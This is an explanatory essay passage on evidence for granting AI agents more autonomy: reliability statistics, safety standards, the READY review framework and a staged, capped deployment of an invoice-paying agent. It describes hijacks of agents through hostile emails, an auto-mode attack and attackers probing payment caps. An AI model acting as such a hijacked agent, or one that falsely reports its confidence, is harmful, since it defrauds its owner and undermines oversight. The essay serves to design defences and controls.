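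The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from its draft guidelines, which classify an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. A tool that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, and neither is one that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, provided that separate safety systems keep working. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the draft's critical infrastructure category covers only operators officially designated as critical entities, so the same system at a utility without that designation would fall outside it.

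The agent in the water example is hard to classify. It may not be high-risk, because its job is to optimise pressure while a separate controller handles safety. But if it chose 3 bar during a fire, people in the higher houses could be in danger. The Commission's draft tends to interpret "high-risk" narrowly. It excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances on the power grid because the link to any harm is indirect, though it accepts that the tool's errors could affect the grid's stability. If the final guidelines keep that approach, a utility could comply with the Act without anyone having checked the worst settings its agent is allowed to choose.

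## What would show that an agent is ready

There are two ways to show that an agent is ready for more authority. One is to check the worst settings it can choose and confirm that its owner could tolerate all of them. The owner then doesn't need to know how often the agent would choose them. The other is to show that harmful failures are rare enough to accept, even if a single one would be ruinous.

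Showing that an agent rarely fails takes far more evidence than showing that its losses are capped. To confirm the $10,000 daily bound on the refund agent from the first section, someone can spend an afternoon reading the payment service's rules, requesting a $51 refund and a 201st refund in one day, and checking that the service rejects both. For the agent with free use of $20 million, the target calculated earlier was at most one hijack in 200,000 days. Nobody can determine that rate by inspecting a language model, so the owner would have to measure it by observing the agent.

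### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, the owner looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which is about 0.05 when pn is 3. If there were failures, the limit is higher, at about 4.7/n after one and 11.8/n after six.

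If the 720 failed attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were all independent, the rule puts the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent. If only the 72 scenarios behind them count as independent, the limit is about 4 per cent.

The lower figure is safe to use only if repeated runs differ as much as separate scenarios do. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the data company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for a job, does not count repeated runs of one case as independent cases. For the agent with $20 million, facing one such attack a day, following that rule raises the highest average loss consistent with the test from about $80,000 a day to about $800,000.

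To show a rate of one day in 200,000, the owner would need 600,000 days without a hijack, or more than 1,600 years.

### What industry demands of safety systems

Engineers who build emergency shut-down systems face a similar problem. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for electronic safety systems. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the chance of failing when needed, and Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, lists those limits. For systems that act more often or all the time, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three gives the amount of testing each level would take.

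| Level | Highest failure rate when needed | Trials without failure | Highest rate of dangerous failures | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million (34,000 years) |

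A thousand copies of an agent running in parallel could complete 300,000 hours of work in less than two weeks, but only if the owner had that much varied, realistic work to give them.

A separate limit greatly reduces what the owner has to prove about the agent. Suppose hijacks succeed on 2 per cent of days, and the payment cap fails once in every 4,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the $20 million is exposed on one day in 200,000. Confirming the cap's failure rate takes 12,000 trials without a failure, which a computer could run overnight.

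The weak point is the cap's independence from the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent can use it to look for flaws in the cap. This is a good reason to keep the cap simple enough for an engineer to read in full.

### Why longer tests are not enough

The classic account of this problem is *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Its main example is the requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This target is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

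Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a program has run for time T without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge of it should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing at T/(T + t). An agent that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing, and a 90 per cent chance of running for about 40 more days. A program would have to run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

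Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In one command and control system, increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious owner has to build up a clean record again after each fix. AI companies release new models every few months, and an agent that switches to a new model starts with little record of its own.

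A developer's good reputation adds only a little confidence. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. The chance of missing it, about 8 per cent, is far too high for an aircraft or a power grid.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the question and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt then moved to the tests themselves, including whether the software that checks the results can detect a failure. They also stressed that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

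Following a standard does not remove the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to IEC 61508 itself, ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate with statistical tests. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still had not agreed on what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system.

### Attackers choose their trials

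All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose an agent mishandles one email in a billion. Random testing would probably never find that email, so the agent would look almost perfectly safe, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day.

Once an attacker discovers an email that exploits the agent, the failure rate depends on how reliably that email works. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode worked 80 per cent of the time, though it would hardly have affected an average over random files. Trials without failures before the discovery are almost no evidence of how the agent will perform in the days after it.

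An owner could instead treat each attacker as a trial. Suppose 30 independent teams each spend a month trying to hijack an agent, and all fail. By the rule of three, fewer than about 10 per cent of similar teams would succeed in a month. That is useful to know, but the test takes 30 team-months, and 10 per cent is still far above one in 200,000. The result also doesn't cover a team that has a year or a better model.

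If strangers can reach an agent, no practical test can show that hijacks are rare enough to justify risking an unbounded loss. Tests can still show whether an agent is worth running when the possible loss is bounded.

### Sending doubtful work to people

READY, which Scale AI published in September 2026, examines how much human review an agent needs to meet a chosen reliability target. Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on clinical audits. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also gives a confidence percentage. READY accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

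The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to find the threshold that required the least review while meeting the target with a margin of five percentage points. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on 375 new cases. An agent qualified only if its reliability still met the target after a statistical allowance for chance. The table shows four of the 16 systems, with a target of 76 per cent.

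| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to clinicians | Reliability with review | Reliability after allowance for luck | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the four models but still failed because its result was too close to the target to rule out luck.

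No clinician reviewed the referred cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent right, and they present every result as conditional on that figure. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got 68 per cent right, but that another system, GPT-5.6 Luna, would qualify only if they got at least 89 per cent right. Given how often people approve dangerous commands, an owner should measure reviewers' accuracy before relying on it.

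Chatrath and colleagues also acknowledge that a result applies only to the kind of cases tested, and that READY does not replace a security review. Its basic target treats all failures as equally bad, although an owner can add a separate limit on severe ones. A target of 76 per cent would allow almost one audit in four to be wrong, which no company would accept for payments.

Relying on an agent's stated confidence is also risky when someone may attack the agent, because a hijacked agent could report 100 per cent confidence in a fraudulent payment. READY allows other signals, so an owner could use one that the agent doesn't control, such as whether the invoice matches an order.

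### Grading evidence by its weakest part

READY produces a number, but the evidence for a deployment often includes things that it makes no sense to average. For example, an agent may have excellent test scores but no evidence that its permissions would hold in a real account. Singh and colleagues propose a "weakest-link" rule for these cases. The owner states a claim, lists every kind of evidence the claim needs, and grades each as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The claim's overall grade can be no higher than the lowest of these.

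One of their examples is an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with simulated websites and tools. Its owner might claim that it can safely use real accounts. The test records are strong evidence of what the agent did, but they are weak evidence about attacks and consequences if the tests included no hidden instructions or irreversible actions. There is no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent in a real account, so the claim as a whole is unsupported.

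Testing the permission controls could raise that grade, but running another thousand simulated tasks would not. The owner can also make the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools. The existing evidence may support that claim well.

Singh and colleagues say that the grades do not give the probability that a system is safe, and that strong grades throughout would not prove it safe, because its parts may interact badly. Someone also has to decide which kinds of evidence a claim needs, and an owner in a hurry could leave out an inconvenient one. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in their examples themselves and ran no new experiments.

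*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a readiness score in which a critical failure, such as a breach of the rules on tool use, blocks release however high the average is. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software that calculates the score.

### Keeping an approval up to date

Validated deployment is the principle that an owner should release an agent only after tests in realistic conditions support the owner's claims about it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when tests are sufficient, so developers use their own judgement. The same test can also pass on one run and fail on the next. In the open-source agent projects the paper cites, only 7 to 8 per cent of tests covered security, performance and similar requirements.

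An approval also goes out of date. READY requires new runs after any material change to the agent, its tools, its surroundings or the kind of work it does. If only the reliability target or the cost of review changes, the owner can recalculate from the old runs. Chatrath and colleagues leave open how an owner should detect gradual changes in the work.

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can change its behavior even without an update. Its owner therefore needs checks on its live work that do not rely on the agent's own reports, and a way to restore an earlier version of its memory.

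### A staged procedure

The six agencies tell owners to deploy agents in phases, expanding access gradually, but owners also need to know what evidence justifies each step. The procedure below assumes at every stage that a hijack may succeed.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What takes autonomy away | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Propose actions that nobody carries out | Its credentials fail when testers try to use them on live systems | Any route to a live system | The owner, in wasted work |
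| 2. Approval | Act within a cap after a person approves | Few enough errors on real cases, and a cap that holds when testers control the agent | Too many errors, or a cap that fails a test | The budget holder who accepted the cap |
| 3. Capped autonomy | Act alone within the same cap | A record from stage 2 that someone has checked independently | Too many errors, an attempt to get around the cap, or a new model or tool | The same budget holder |
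| 4. A larger cap | Act alone within a higher limit | Results on the kind of work that the higher limit will admit | The same events, or the loss of insurance | An insurer or other party that has agreed in writing |

The owner should set the triggers in advance, and software outside the agent should apply them. Otherwise people may dismiss each warning because nothing bad has happened yet. Naming who bears the loss means someone who would have to pay has accepted the cap. When the loss would fall on people who have not agreed to it, such as residents near a water main, the agent can advance only if physical limits protect them.

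Nobody has shown that staged procedures prevent more losses than simpler rules. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a six-phase process with decision gates, but say it has not yet been empirically validated.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company pays 100 invoices each working day, worth $150,000 in total, from an account that holds $20 million. Thirty of them are for $500 or less and add up to $7,500. A clerk who costs $40 an hour spends four minutes on each invoice, so handling the 30 small ones costs $80 a day.

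Experts disagree on how to classify this job. Syed and colleagues put managing financial accounts in the second-highest of their four risk tiers, where harm is significant but recoverable. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions as irreversible. Whether a payment can be recovered depends largely on who receives it, so the company lets the agent pay only suppliers on a list that the agent cannot edit.

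In stage 1, the agent proposes payments for all 2,000 invoices over 20 working days while clerks pay them as usual. It has no payment credentials or outside connection. It gets six wrong, so its error rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent (11.8/2,000). If each error lost the whole invoice, errors on the small invoices would cost at most about $45 a day on average. That is less than the $80 in wages, so the company continues with the small invoices only.

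In stage 2, the bank rejects any payment from the agent above $500 and any that would take the day's total above $10,000. Every Friday it suspends the agent until a second employee has compared the week's payments with the invoices. If the approving clerk says yes to everything, the company can lose at most $50,000, which the finance director agrees to cover from the department's budget. Before the stage begins, testers use the agent's credentials to try to pay a stranger, pay $501 and exceed the daily total with small payments, and the bank must refuse all three.

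The agent handles about 600 small invoices a month. At an error rate of 0.3 per cent it would make about two mistakes, so the company returns it to stage 1 if it makes six or more in a month. This would give a false alarm in about one month in 100. If the error rate rose to 2 per cent, the agent would reach that threshold in about 98 months out of 100.

The company also plants fake requests among the real ones. If the clerk approves them, the clerk's other approvals are poor evidence that the agent was right, and the company has to rely on the Friday comparison.

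**Stage 3** begins after three months below the trigger. The agent then pays the small invoices without approval. The worst-case loss is still $50,000, because the company never counted on the clerk to limit it.

Losses from hijacks could still outweigh the agent's benefits. At the 2 per cent daily rate used earlier for Claude Opus 5, hijacks would cost an average of $200 a day if each wasted the full $10,000. The company might recover much of that money, because the supplier list would limit most hijacks to overpaying genuine suppliers. If it recovered 90 per cent, the average would fall to $20 a day.

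Meanwhile the agent keeps proposing payments for the 70 larger invoices, which clerks still pay, because success with small invoices would not show that it can handle large ones. After six months it has made four mistakes in 8,400 proposals, so its error rate on the larger invoices is probably below 0.11 per cent. At that rate, mistakes would cost at most about $155 a day, compared with about $185 in wages, provided that they are no more common on the largest invoices than on the rest.

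**Stage 4.** The company considers a cap of $200,000 a day, which would cover all 100 invoices. It could then lose up to $1 million before the Friday check. An insurer offers to cover everything above the first $50,000. But with the same hijack rate and recovery, hijacks would cost $400 a day on average, more than the $267 the company would save in wages. On these terms, the agent should stay at stage 3.

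The company could have its payment system match each larger invoice to an order and a delivery record that the agent cannot edit. A hijacked agent could then pay a real bill early but could not get a fake one paid. Testers would have to try to get around this check before the cap rose, and the insurer would still need to cover $950,000 in case the check failed.

The company could raise the cap again if someone agreed to bear the larger loss. A good record alone could not justify removing the cap, because ten years without a hijack would be less than 1 per cent of the 600,000 days needed.
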